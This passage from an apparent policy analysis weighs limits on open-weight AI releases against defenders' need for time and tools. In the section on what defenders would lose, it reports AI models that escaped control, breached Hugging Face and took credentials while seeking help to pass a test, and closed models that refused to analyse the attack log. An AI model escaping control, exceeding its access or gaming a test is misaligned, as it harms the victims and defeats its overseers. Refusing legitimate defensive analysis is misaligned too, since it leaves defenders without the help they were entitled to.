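| United States and EU | Chinese companies | 0 to 2 months |
| United States and China | Mistral | 1 to 6 months |
| All three | Companies elsewhere, or anyone below the threshold | 5 to 19 months |

These are rough estimates, and a single release could change them. Louie's *GLM-5.2 Closes Most of the Open-Weight Gap in Ten Weeks* reports that Z.ai's score on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's index rose from 40 to 51 between April and June 2026, which left it only nine points behind Claude Fable 5. An unknown company that improved as fast could eliminate most of the delay from the three-way coalition. A leak could do the same, as could a team that moved to a country outside the rule. If the law only makes developers wait six months,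 it can add at most six months of delay, no matter who joins.

### What defenders could do with the time

Toner calls the time between a capability appearing in the best private models and spreading to everyone an "adaptation buffer". She thinks trying to keep a dangerous ability out of reach indefinitely is a mistake, because copying it gets cheaper every year and the controls would have to become increasingly invasive. She would use the buffer to prepare society for attackers having the ability. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare.

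Besides delaying releases, Toner's other method for lengthening the buffer is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts before the closed model exists. Seeing a threat six months earlier gives officials as much extra time as a six-month release limit, without taking away anyone's access to a model. But a forecast can be wrong, and a government may find it hard to spend money on a danger that has not yet appeared.

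*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) groups preparations by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, hospitals can stock protective equipment, and governments can prepare factories to make vaccines quickly. For hacking, Toner suggests helping the operators of power grids and other vital services change their security practices, and using the newest models in defensive software. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

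Some of this work can be done during a delay of several months. A hospital group can buy masks, and a software company can fix known flaws. But the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast and relied on years of earlier research. The Indian Express reports Amodei's view that defending against a weaponised pandemic virus would take several years in the best case. Even the longest delay in the table would cover only part of the preparation for biology.

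In theory, a delay would help defenders more in computer security. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the British government estimates that AI's hacking capabilities double every four months. At that rate, a six-month lag makes the best private models 2.8 times as capable at hacking as the public ones, and a further five months would make them 6.7 times as capable. Defenders with access to the private models could use them to find flaws before attackers did.

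The months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 suggest that extra time alone is not enough. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access through Project Glasswing. Aspen Digital found that Mythos and other new models sped up the discovery of flaws, but repairs did not speed up to match. A delay would help more if governments also paid for people to check, test and install fixes, especially in small hospitals and local utilities.

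Whether Glasswing gave defenders a real lead is disputed. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results from older open-weight models. Yet GLM-5.3, a much newer open model, came close to Mythos Preview only after about five months. Both findings could be right if skilled researchers can get much more from an old model than ordinary attackers can. In that case, a release limit would mostly slow less skilled attackers.

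Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Someone could find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking, or AI could advance so quickly that several new dangers appear at once. She still prefers preparation to indefinite restriction, partly because local governments and private companies can do much of the preparation without an international agreement.

### What defenders would lose

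A limit on open-weight releases could deprive defenders of models that are useful for investigating attacks. When OpenAI's escaped models breached Hugging Face, they were looking for information that would help them pass a test, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the breach from a log of more than 17,000 events, but closed models refused because the log was full of real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

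According to Hugging Face's own disclosure, the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the damage after its monitoring system, which uses a language model it does not name, had already raised the alarm. Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin both reported instead that it used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would still have known about the intrusion but might have taken days longer to learn which credentials the agents had taken.

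Running the model locally also kept those credentials, and the attackers' data, inside Hugging Face. A closed model with fewer restrictions for approved security teams would have solved the refusals, but the company would have had to send the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack.

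A release limit could have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2. Z.ai published the weights in mid-June, less than a month before the break-in. If China had required a six-month wait throughout 2026, Hugging Face would have had to use a model finished by mid-January. A six-week licence test would also have delayed GLM-5.2 until after the attack, but GLM-5.1, from April, would have been available. No published test appears to show whether GLM-5.1 could have done the work. The limit would not have affected the attackers, which were closed models.

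An exception could let security teams receive new weights privately while everyone else waited. It would have met both of Hugging Face's needs if the company had joined the scheme before the attack. But each copy increases the risk of a leak. If 1,000 teams each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights during the waiting period, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. An authority could reduce that risk by approving fewer teams, such as national response centres and large security companies, and requiring them to help smaller organisations. A hospital under attack would then have to wait for one of those teams to be free.
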